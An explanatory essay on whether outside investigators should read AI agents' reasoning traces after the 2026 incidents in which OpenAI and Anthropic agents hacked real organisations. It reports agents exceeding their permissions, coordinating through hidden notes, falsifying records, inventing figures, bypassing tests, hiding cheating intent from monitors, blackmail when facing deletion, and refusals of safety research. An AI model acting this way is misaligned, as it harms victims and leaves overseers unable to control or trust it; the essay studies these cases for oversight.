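# Whether independent investigators should get access to AI models' reasoning traces after harmful actions

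## What a reasoning trace records and who holds it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Before most steps, the model writes some reasoning in more or less ordinary language. This text is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the company that trained the model (its developer) usually has a copy. If the agent does harm, such as by breaking into a computer system, the trace may be the only record of what the agent was considering when it acted.

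Whether anyone outside the company should be able to read that record became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. An independent investigator, meaning a person or body outside the developer and not paid by it, could see the agents' reasoning only if the developer agreed. Both companies agreed to give outsiders access on privately negotiated terms. Such terms can include redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication.

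### The loop and its records

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that passes its commands to tools and returns the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this program scaffolding. The model reasons, issues a command, receives the result and reasons again, until it gives a final answer or its run ends. No person has to step in. In the test runs that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models worked this way for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

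An invented example shows what an agent's run leaves behind. A travel agency uses an agent that runs on a developer's model, and a clerk asks it for a hotel's room rates for next month. The agent also receives the agency's standing instructions, which limit it to public web pages. The hotel's rates page is empty. The agent writes in its reasoning trace: "Rates page blank. Old forum post has a staff login for the booking system. Not public, so probably not allowed. Clerk needs rates today. Try it." The agent sends the login, which the booking system accepts, then requests the rates and receives 31 rows. It gives the clerk a table of prices.

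The transcript is the full record of this run: the instructions, the reasoning trace, the actions and the results, in order. Several narrower records cover the same events, and it matters which of them an investigator gets. The final output is the table of prices. The action log contains the login, the download and the server's replies. The raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it, including the remark that the login was probably not allowed. Commercial products usually show their users a summary instead, which a second model may write. Here the summary might read "Found the rates in the hotel's booking system," which is accurate but omits the remark about the login, the line an investigator would most want.

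Real raw traces can be just as clipped. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside group's report on the OpenAI agents, quotes an agent considering whether its thoughts are logged: "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." Real transcripts are also much longer than the hotel example. Many in the OpenAI case ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write.

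### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with certain safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had been leaving one another notes in an internal store of software packages since May. On 8 July agents began to exploit a flaw in that store to reach the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face and informed the company the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

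Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they did not need to break out of anything.

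Two more cases came to light in August. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The model's internet access in that test was intentional, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Later that month, while assembling transcripts to share with an outside investigator, Anthropic found a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also attacked a real target. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. By September Anthropic had also withdrawn part of its first explanation of the July cases, which had relied on the models' stated beliefs.

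### Who can see what

Most commercial agents run on models that the developer operates on its own servers and sells as a service. The arrangement is then usually something like the following, with the hotel example in brackets.

| | Final output | Action log | Summary of reasoning | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Firm that deploys the agent (the agency) | Yes | Yes, through its own scaffolding | Usually | Rarely |
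| Victim (the hotel) | No | Only what reached its own systems | No | No |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Who holds the trace depends on who runs the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that others can run it on their own machines. Whoever runs the model then has the raw trace, and the developer may never see it.

Victims have the least evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. The company later published a fuller timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face reconstructed from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used. Most victims will not find such logs, and even with them Hugging Face had to infer what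 the agents were trying to achieve. The three organisations in Anthropic's first report had even less evidence. Anthropic had been able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed that anything had happened.

In both companies' test incidents, the developer was also the deploying firm and the user, because it had set the agents' tasks. So there was no customer who might have kept a partial copy of the record. The closest equivalent to a customer was Irregular, the company that had built the environments for Anthropic's tests. It took part in the review and began its own investigation.

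Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. They argue that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They propose that developers and deploying firms retain specified information of this kind and hand it over on request.

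That proposal assumes that the records still exist when someone asks for them. For internal tests and training, the incidents give a rough lower bound on how long developers keep transcripts. Anthropic still had the January run in August, and its search of 481 million transcripts covered tests, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. OpenAI could still describe individual training runs from early May when it investigated in July and August. But these records happened to survive, which is a weaker assurance than a commitment to keep them for a stated time. For customers' runs, privacy terms and contracts govern what is kept, and some business contracts require the developer to keep nothing once the run is over. If an agent did harm while working for such a customer, there might be no raw trace to request.

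A surviving transcript can also be incomplete. Most of the transcripts METR examined lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because a reset of the container (the isolated software environment in which an agent works) erased the most recent entries. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it did not have enough time to reconstruct these, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time.

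### METR, Redwood Research and the steps of access

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the group that examined the OpenAI transcripts, is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it does accept access to models and free use of them, which at OpenAI was worth an estimated $400,000. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces, for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

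Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against the people who run them. One of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, worked under a contract with METR on the OpenAI investigation, alongside METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR and Redwood Research both posted the resulting report, dated 26 August.

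"Access to the traces" can mean quite different things. The arrangements of 2026 suggest five steps, from the least access to the most.

1. Published excerpts. Anyone can read these, but the developer has a say in what they contain. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw trace. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Anthropic went further for a single run and released the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry.

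2. Selected transcripts, read on the developer's premises. On their first two visits the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had put this set together by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used.

3. A complete set of transcripts. For the third visit OpenAI used a broader rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. These were the ExploitGym runs of two models, between 7 and 13 July, whose text contained the address of the message board on which the agents had been coordinating. That brought the total to about 1,300. To see how complete the set was, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity there.

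4. The ability to run the model. With this an investigator can do resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often with the evidence edited, to see whether its actions change. METR could not do so with the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers too. Anthropic, by contrast, was discussing sampling access for METR to the models in its incidents from the start.

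5. Access to staff and training data. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI also redacted some of the context on how it had trained and used the main model.

A developer can grant a later step and withhold an earlier one, as OpenAI did when it made its researchers available but not the model. In practice, the second and third steps differed in more than the quantity of material. During the first two visits, the investigators thought PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of their joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for a single agent that had given the others hundreds of assignments. Investigators who see only a set chosen by someone else's search terms also cannot easily tell how common a behaviour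 was, because they do not know what the search missed.

Anthropic's agreements are near the top of the list. Its contract with METR for its own incidents gives METR transcripts from beyond the period in which they took place and lets employees share confidential information. The contract initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get broader, "employee-like access" for general risk assessments. Outside assessors who work inside a developer on such terms are known as embedded evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not have access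 to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

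## The case for giving investigators the traces

The case for access starts with the need to decide what to change after an agent has done harm. The right change depends on the cause, which often lies in what the agent was trying to do, and the raw trace is the most direct record of that. The developer holds the trace and has an interest in interpreting it leniently, so somebody else should read it too. METR, Ezell and colleagues, and several researchers who study model behaviour have each argued for parts of this case, and some parts are stronger than others.

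### Causes and remedies

The travel agency's agent wrote that using the hotel's staff login was probably not allowed, and then used it. It already had the rule, so adding a line to its instructions might change little. If it had thought the login was open to anyone, an added line would probably have prevented more trouble.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about model forensics (working out why a model took a bad action), gives a starker example, in which a model deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and only trying to make a program run faster, the developer can block destructive commands until a user approves them. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the block, and the developer needs a sturdier and more expensive defence.

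The case for giving investigators the traces is limited by the fact that some remedies don't depend on motive. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and nobody needs a reasoning trace to discover an open connection. But OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation. How strong the isolation has to be depends on how hard the agents will try to escape, so even this remedy requires some understanding of the agents.

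For a fuller list of what an investigator might be looking for, Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation, where investigators follow an accident back through a chain of causes, from a company's practices down to an individual's slip. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors are choices in development and design that stay the same from one run to the next, such as the training data, the learning method, the standing instructions and the scaffolding.
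- Contextual factors belong to the particular run: the task, the tools and the information the agent came across.
- Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. The framework treats these as visible flaws in the agent's behaviour and makes no claim that the agent has a human-like mind.

Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. Microsoft has since fixed it. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private information without the user doing anything. The system factor was that the scaffolding failed to catch the malicious text coming in or the private data going out. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read.

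The cognitive error is harder to identify from public information. Copilot may have failed to tell the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would call for a better way of marking which text comes from the user, while the second would suggest a problem in the model's training. To find out which happened, Ezell and colleagues want to see the reasoning traces, along with the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, and the change logs for Copilot's defences.

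They list seven kinds of activity record, of which only three help with all three groups of causes: reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. They recommend that developers and deploying firms keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component for a default period, which the firms can extend if an investigation begins. Agents that handle riskier work, such as a user's financial decisions, would justify a longer period. Developers should also keep a log of changes to each model version and, where they supply the tools, a record of each tool's state before, during and after use.

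When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days, or up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. If nobody noticed an incident for two months, an investigator could have nothing left to read.

### What the agent was trying to do

An alarming action is weak evidence of an alarming motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which researchers investigated worrying behaviour and found a more benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when the real ones contained planted defamatory material about Anthropic. This looked like deception on the company's behalf, but Anthropic found that the model had read the planted text as a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people 86% of the time in a test where it faced deletion. The rate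 fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction telling it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

The list supports the claim that someone needs to investigate motives, but it less clearly supports reading traces. In several of the ten cases, the researchers made the behaviour disappear, or nearly so, by rewording the prompt, which requires running the model. The writers also chose the cases to persuade, and most come from artificial tests.

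Traces matter more for the post's next distinction, between misalignment and mistakes. It counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was doing harm. An action log is poor evidence of what an agent knew. The hotel's server would have recorded the same login in either case. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions, describes agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable some tests and then quietly disabled them. Without the reasoning, an investigator would see only that the tests were disabled.

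Investigators also have a technical reason to expect the trace to be useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises disclosures from four developers about the design of their most capable models early that year. None of those models could reason through a long series of steps without writing them down. The report also describes an exercise in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost at once.

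Ezell and colleagues themselves warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced its action. It is therefore more defensible to treat a trace as a source of hypotheses to test than as proof of why the model acted.

The model forensics researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, to add an automatic error check to a code library and commit the change. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. Its traces contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested something like laziness.

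The researchers then tested this hypothesis and found that the model cheated less as the number of errors fell, as the hypothesis predicted. They also checked whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove, by letting it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. It did not pick the narrow review more often after cheating. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they allowed that the second test could have missed it. They got the hypothesis from the traces but needed the model itself to test it.

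### METR's questions and the access they need

METR asks for both in its proposal of 28 July 2026, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which appears on its *Updates* page. (A model's propensities are what it tends to do, rather than what it can do.) The proposal came a week after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to open deep investigations into the most serious, which independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth.

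Some of the questions are about the scope and character of the misbehaviour, and the rest are about its root causes. METR lists the kinds of access separately from the questions. The pairing below is approximate because most of the questions draw on more than one kind of access.

| Question | Access that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| *Scope:* Which models took part, in what conditions, and with which safeguards on? | Complete transcripts or the test environments; interviews with staff |
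| *Scope:* How did the agents' reasoning change over the incident? Did they deceive people or collude? | Complete transcripts, including reasoning traces |
| *Scope:* Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Running the models in similar situations |
| *Root cause:* Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? Did it emerge suddenly? | Automated searches of training data; interviews with staff |
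| *Root cause:* Will the developer's planned fixes deal with the causes reliably? | Running the models; the training evidence |

The searches of training data would use classifiers to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. These classifiers are in effect AI models given a written description of what to look for. For still more thorough work, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how that part affected the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and proposes narrower first inquiries to get basic facts to the public sooner.

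Traces are central to only one row of this table. An investigator with all the traces and nothing else could give a good account of the incident but have little idea where the behaviour came from. The August inquiry at OpenAI left out the questions about training.

Even complete access may not show where a model's reasoning came from. Anthropic could search all of its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning in its most worrying case, the Claude Mythos 5 incident, and it did not find a single root cause. It did find that such reasoning had not become more frequent during training, which suggests the training environments did not directly encourage it. This finding is useful to anyone choosing a remedy, but outsiders who cannot see the training data have to take it on trust.

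### How often the need arises

One serious incident might justify a one-off arrangement, but METR has evidence that the need recurs. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it collected 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permissions) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

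None of the 44 cases involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing evidence from its transcript, so the records were still there to read. But in October METR warned that AI systems could start to cover up their misbehaviour, and argued for protecting logging tools as critical security infrastructure.

The count of 44 incidents does not measure how often such incidents happen. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it, and METR picked these as the most interesting from a larger pool that included more than 100 solutions obtained by cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies reported the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe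 incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

METR had the raw traces for its own 18 cases in the collection, but for the public cases it had to rely on what the developer chose to publish. That was often so little that METR found the incidents hard to grade and interpret.

Later reports suggest that 44 was a small sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in around 2% of sessions. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing a report by Axios, says OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Outside investigators could not spend weeks on each one, so METR's plan depends on someone picking out the serious cases, which developers currently do themselves.

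### The developer as its own investigator

The same company would then both select the incidents and explain them. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that a lab in this position reaches the technical evidence first but is under financial, competitive and political pressure to settle quickly on a coherent story. The lab may therefore be badly placed to judge how much the evidence matters. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share what they find.

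There is some support for this in the record of 2026, though more for haste than for self-interest. Anthropic's first account of its July incidents was milder than its second. The company attributed the difference to its wish to disclose quickly, and it published the correction itself. OpenAI announced six unflattering cases on 16 September. In one, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county used an exposed access key without authorisation, failed to get the figures and invented some. A company trying to hide its failures would probably not have volunteered that. But OpenAI had discovered the case on 25 May, nearly four months earlier, and nobody outside the company could have known to ask about it. OpenAI has since promised to publish such cases faster, even before it has fully fixed the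 behaviour.

Mild readings are also sometimes correct. Three of the ten benign explanations in the model forensics post came from Anthropic's investigations of its own models. In one of these, the UK AI Security Institute had found Claude models refusing to help with some kinds of safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI. Anthropic suggested that the models might have thought the requests were attempts to trick them, which may well be right. But an outsider cannot tell a correct explanation from a convenient one if the only people who have read the traces work for the company, and this is a problem for an honest developer as much as for the public.

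It also matters which outsiders read the traces. METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that in the Frontier Risk Report it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own non-public information, or withdraw without any announcement before approving its release. METR also has a stake in its proposal because it raises money partly to investigate incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who would prefer a federal body that can compel evidence.

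Investigators could read the full traces and publish very little of what they read, so the raw traces need not become public. Ezell and colleagues propose roughly this arrangement, with redacted reports for general use and fuller logs on request. They concede that this leaves the public relying on conclusions it cannot check, and suggest releasing part of the incident data or reporting regularly on trends to oversight bodies.

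## The case for keeping the traces with the developer

Developers have better reasons to withhold raw traces from the public than from an investigator who has promised confidentiality. If investigators read everything and publish little, as Ezell and colleagues propose, most of the objections become much weaker. Even then, the investigator may leak the traces, and a developer that expects a harsh report may stop inviting investigators.

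### Trade secrets and distillation

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they fear the findings could reveal trade secrets. A rival could use raw traces to copy the model's abilities or work out how the developer trained it.

Distillation is a way to copy a strong model's abilities into a weaker one. The copier gives the strong model a set of problems, collects its answers or reasoning, and trains the weaker model to produce the same text. Final answers teach the weaker model little about how to solve the problems. The trace for a mathematics problem can run to pages, including the wrong turns and the checks that caught them, even though the answer may be a single number.

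Training on a small number of another model's traces can sometimes improve a model substantially. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models and trained an open-weight model on them. Its score on a set of hard competition problems rose from about 27% to 50%. The open-weight model must already have had much of the underlying ability, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 traces are enough to build a leading model. But it helps explain why developers guard traces more closely than answers. The White House has also raised concerns about distillation, alleging in a memo that China was running "industrial-scale" efforts to distil American models, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026).

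When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw traces. It cited competitive advantage, user experience, and its wish to keep the traces useful for monitoring the model.

The Hugging Face inquiry produced some small examples of what a rival might learn about a developer's methods. PHASEONE, the agent that gave the others hundreds of assignments, had a longer name, part of which METR had to replace with "big" to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. The missing part was presumably a figure for the agent's budget, the amount of work it could do before its run ended. OpenAI also removed some figures about the length of the transcripts.

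The traces METR examined showed concern that the scorer (the automated program that decides whether an agent has passed a test task) would look at the agents' actions, but seemingly no concern that it might read their reasoning. METR suggested that this might be a result of training, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Investigators are there to draw such conclusions about how a model was trained, but competitors would be glad to draw them too. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), a summary of the Reuters story, describes the same concern among researchers, that what companies regard as a trade secret often overlaps with information about a model's risks.

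The objection is more serious when more text gets out. A competitor who obtained all the transcripts METR read would have valuable training data, but a few dozen snippets of a sentence or two would be nearly useless for distillation. The snippets might still reveal a detail about training, but the developer can remove it, as OpenAI did with PHASEONE's name. If an investigator reads the traces in confidence, neither problem arises unless the text leaks.

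### What the thirty-excerpt limit cost

OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty of its 100 or more raw excerpts. In a footnote, METR attributes the limit only to "IP reasons." In its paraphrases, METR used angle brackets wherever it was unsure what the agent had meant.

The limit probably did not change METR's conclusions, because the investigators had read the originals. METR also states that, except where noted, OpenAI made no further redactions important to those conclusions. The limit instead affected readers who might want to check METR's interpretation.

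In a transcript from 26 June, an agent discovers that other agents have been leaving one another notes. In METR's paraphrase, it remarks that they are "abusing properties to make a bulletin board". Readers of the public report can't tell whether "abusing" was the agent's word or METR's. If it was the agent's, the agent may have recognised at once that this was improper, or it may have meant only that the others were using a feature in a way its designers hadn't planned, which is a common sense of the word among programmers. If it was METR's, the passage is no evidence either way.

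The same goes for pronouns. In several of the raw excerpts a single agent writes "we", while many of the paraphrases have "I". One agent that had just seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have wrote, "We just poisoned ourselves". METR may have changed "we" to "I" to make the English more natural, or the agents may have used both. The difference may only be a habit of the model's, but METR had to assess how far the agents had worked as a group, and a linguist or a rival researcher might want to see the originals before dismissing it.

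Some paraphrases also contain gaps that another reader might have filled. In one, an agent considers a Hugging Face dataset it has no permission to open. Its thought begins with "Interesting", followed by METR's placeholder, "unknown" in angle brackets. Someone at Hugging Face might have recognised the missing term.

These losses are modest. Nothing suggests that METR misread the passages, and a sceptic would learn more from a few complete transcripts than from another seventy excerpts. But protection against distillation doesn't explain the limit well. A competitor might learn something from the exact style of the traces, for example about how OpenAI trains its models to reason briefly, but thirty excerpts are enough to show that style.

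METR has published criteria for judging cuts of this kind. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it read the full text of Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might take actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It then judged the passages missing from the public version on four points:

- Scope: what kind of material the company removed, and how much of it.
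- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether anything missing bears on a point on which METR and the company disagree.

Anthropic had cut five passages. It cited intellectual property for four of them, and METR broadly agreed, although it found that one contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic cut the fifth for public safety, a reason METR would have labelled "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though part of one could have been published with little harm to the company. METR had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier Anthropic report in October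 2025.

The thirty-excerpt limit does well on materiality but worse on justification, because "IP" is a very general reason for paraphrasing dozens of short remarks about cheating on a test.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report also shows a more serious drawback of confidentiality. Anthropic had written that the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than its predecessors. METR objected that Anthropic needed to analyse why. Anthropic then explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection. The public knows that METR found the explanation satisfactory, but not what it is. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave each piece of private information out of the report.

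### Credentials, techniques and other people's data

A transcript of a successful attack can serve as instructions for the next one. The agents in the Hugging Face attack found working credentials on the internet and posted them for other agents to use. They also worked out how to upload a dataset that made Hugging Face's server return unrelated files. METR describes such methods in outline, but the transcripts contain the commands. METR even left out some of the search terms that OpenAI had used to select transcripts, because they named outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident.

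Transcripts can also contain any data the agent took. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. If the travel agency's agent had downloaded guests' bookings instead of room rates, the guests' names would be in its transcript and quite possibly in its reasoning. A customer's ordinary run may include confidential documents the customer supplied. Publishing such material could expose the private affairs of people who had nothing to do with the incident.

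Anthropic relied on this kind of objection in July. It wrote that it would release one transcript but could not release the others for the time being, "to protect the organizations affected". In the same paragraph, it said it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all of them. So Anthropic treated protecting victims as a reason not to publish the transcripts, but saw no conflict between protecting victims and letting an investigator read them.

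Some of the danger in publishing transcripts can be reduced, because the victim can revoke a stolen password and repair the flaw, and the developer can mask names before release. The techniques remain a problem for longer, since they may work on other organisations that haven't repaired the same flaw. This is a stronger reason not to publish OpenAI's transcripts than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, while the Claude models in the July report used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Masking transcripts of millions of tokens is also slow, and nobody can take back a credential that is missed and published. These are practical reasons to release transcripts late and selectively, and to ask the victims first.

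### The transcript that Anthropic released

In July, Anthropic promised to release one "lightly redacted" transcript within a week, from the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Anthropic (2026) released it on 9 September with its fuller assessment of the incidents, so that others could build on the analysis.

According to Anthropic's timeline, the run lasted 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 and settled on the malicious package between actions 60 and 69. It then spent hundreds of actions looking for an email account and a phone number, and briefly for money, before it published the package at around action 1,400. One of the machines that installed the package leaked credentials, and the model used them to get into a real company's database. It was preparing another package when the session timed out.

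The release lets outsiders check the parts of Anthropic's account that depend on the wording of the trace. For example, Anthropic identifies five places where the model noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated, and says the model was not considering a harmful action in any of them. At action 60, however, the model finds a public service that works either way and moves on to a piece of attack code. Anthropic may have discounted this because the exercise had asked the model to attack a fictional target. A sceptic who thinks the distinction is less clear can now argue the point from the released text, which is a stronger basis than excerpts picked by Anthropic would have been.

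The release covers one of seven runs. Anthropic has not released the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, though those were the runs it described in July as the most serious in their impact. It has also not released the January run of the early Opus 4.6 or the run of its internal research model, which stopped after realising that its target was real. Readers therefore cannot compare how the models reasoned as they came to suspect that a target was real. To Anthropic's credit, it released the run it found most worrying as evidence about a model's character, when it could have picked the one in which the model stopped.

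Anthropic has much the same commercial interests as OpenAI, and its decision suggests that publishing one agent's run is a tolerable risk. It is weaker evidence about the risk of publishing 1,300 transcripts from agents that were constantly exchanging messages. OpenAI would have to check each transcript for other people's secrets, and one transcript might make little sense without the rest.

Greg Casar, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, led a letter from members of Congress to each company on 10 August asking for the logs. Both companies replied, but neither provided them. OpenAI told the lawmakers that it was building automated ways to shut down AI systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI had also pointed to METR's investigation, but Casar (2026) replied that six days of supervised access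 for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release.

Anthropic had assured the lawmakers that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the three July incidents. In his letter to the company, Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside it could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. A week later Anthropic published its own tests. The classifiers that screen its products for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but another safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent, would have stopped only 7% of the internal research model's actions. An outsider can now try a different safeguard on the Mythos 5 transcript, but has to accept Anthropic's figures for the other incidents.

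Casar was asking for publication, and the objections about secrets and victims do apply to that. Lawmakers could also read the logs in confidence. According to Anews, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in April, in separate classified sessions, about the hacking abilities of their new models.

### Pressure on training

Publication might also make the traces unreliable as evidence. They are useful largely because developers try not to train the model to make them presentable. A company that expected its model's reasoning to appear in the newspapers would have a motive to penalise reckless or incriminating remarks during training. The model might then learn to leave out such remarks without changing its behaviour.

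In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read the traces of another that cheated on programming tasks. At first the cheating was easy to spot because the model wrote about it. The researchers then penalised traces that showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but hid its intention.

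OpenAI had already made a related argument in 2024. It wanted to monitor o1 by reading its reasoning, so it would not train the traces to comply with its content policies, and it did not want to show users traces without that training. This is a better argument for withholding traces than competitive advantage, because investigators want the traces to stay informative as much as the company does.

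The concern that disclosure would push companies to make the traces look better applies mainly to routine publication. A company has much less reason to do this for a rare investigation in which a few people read the traces under a confidentiality agreement. The choice is also the company's, and it could promise not to train on the traces and let an investigator with access to the training records check. Even without outside access, a developer may be tempted to train away anything alarming that its own staff and monitors find in the traces.

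Models may also react to what people publish. The ExploitGym agents had read the public paper about their test, and METR found that they had wrongly concluded from it that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Many then looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. If future models read incident reports, they could learn that investigators also read their reasoning. This could happen even if the reports quoted no traces, so keeping the traces confidential would not prevent it unless investigators also kept quiet about their methods. The risk is speculative and seems small compared with that of leaving incidents unexplained, but it could grow as models get better at controlling what they write.

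### Candour

Reports by outside investigators might also lead developers to keep outsiders away from future incidents. METR raises this concern in its report on the OpenAI agents, saying that it does not want to discourage companies from sharing information about misbehaving models. The concern affected METR's judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. Feedback from OpenAI also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

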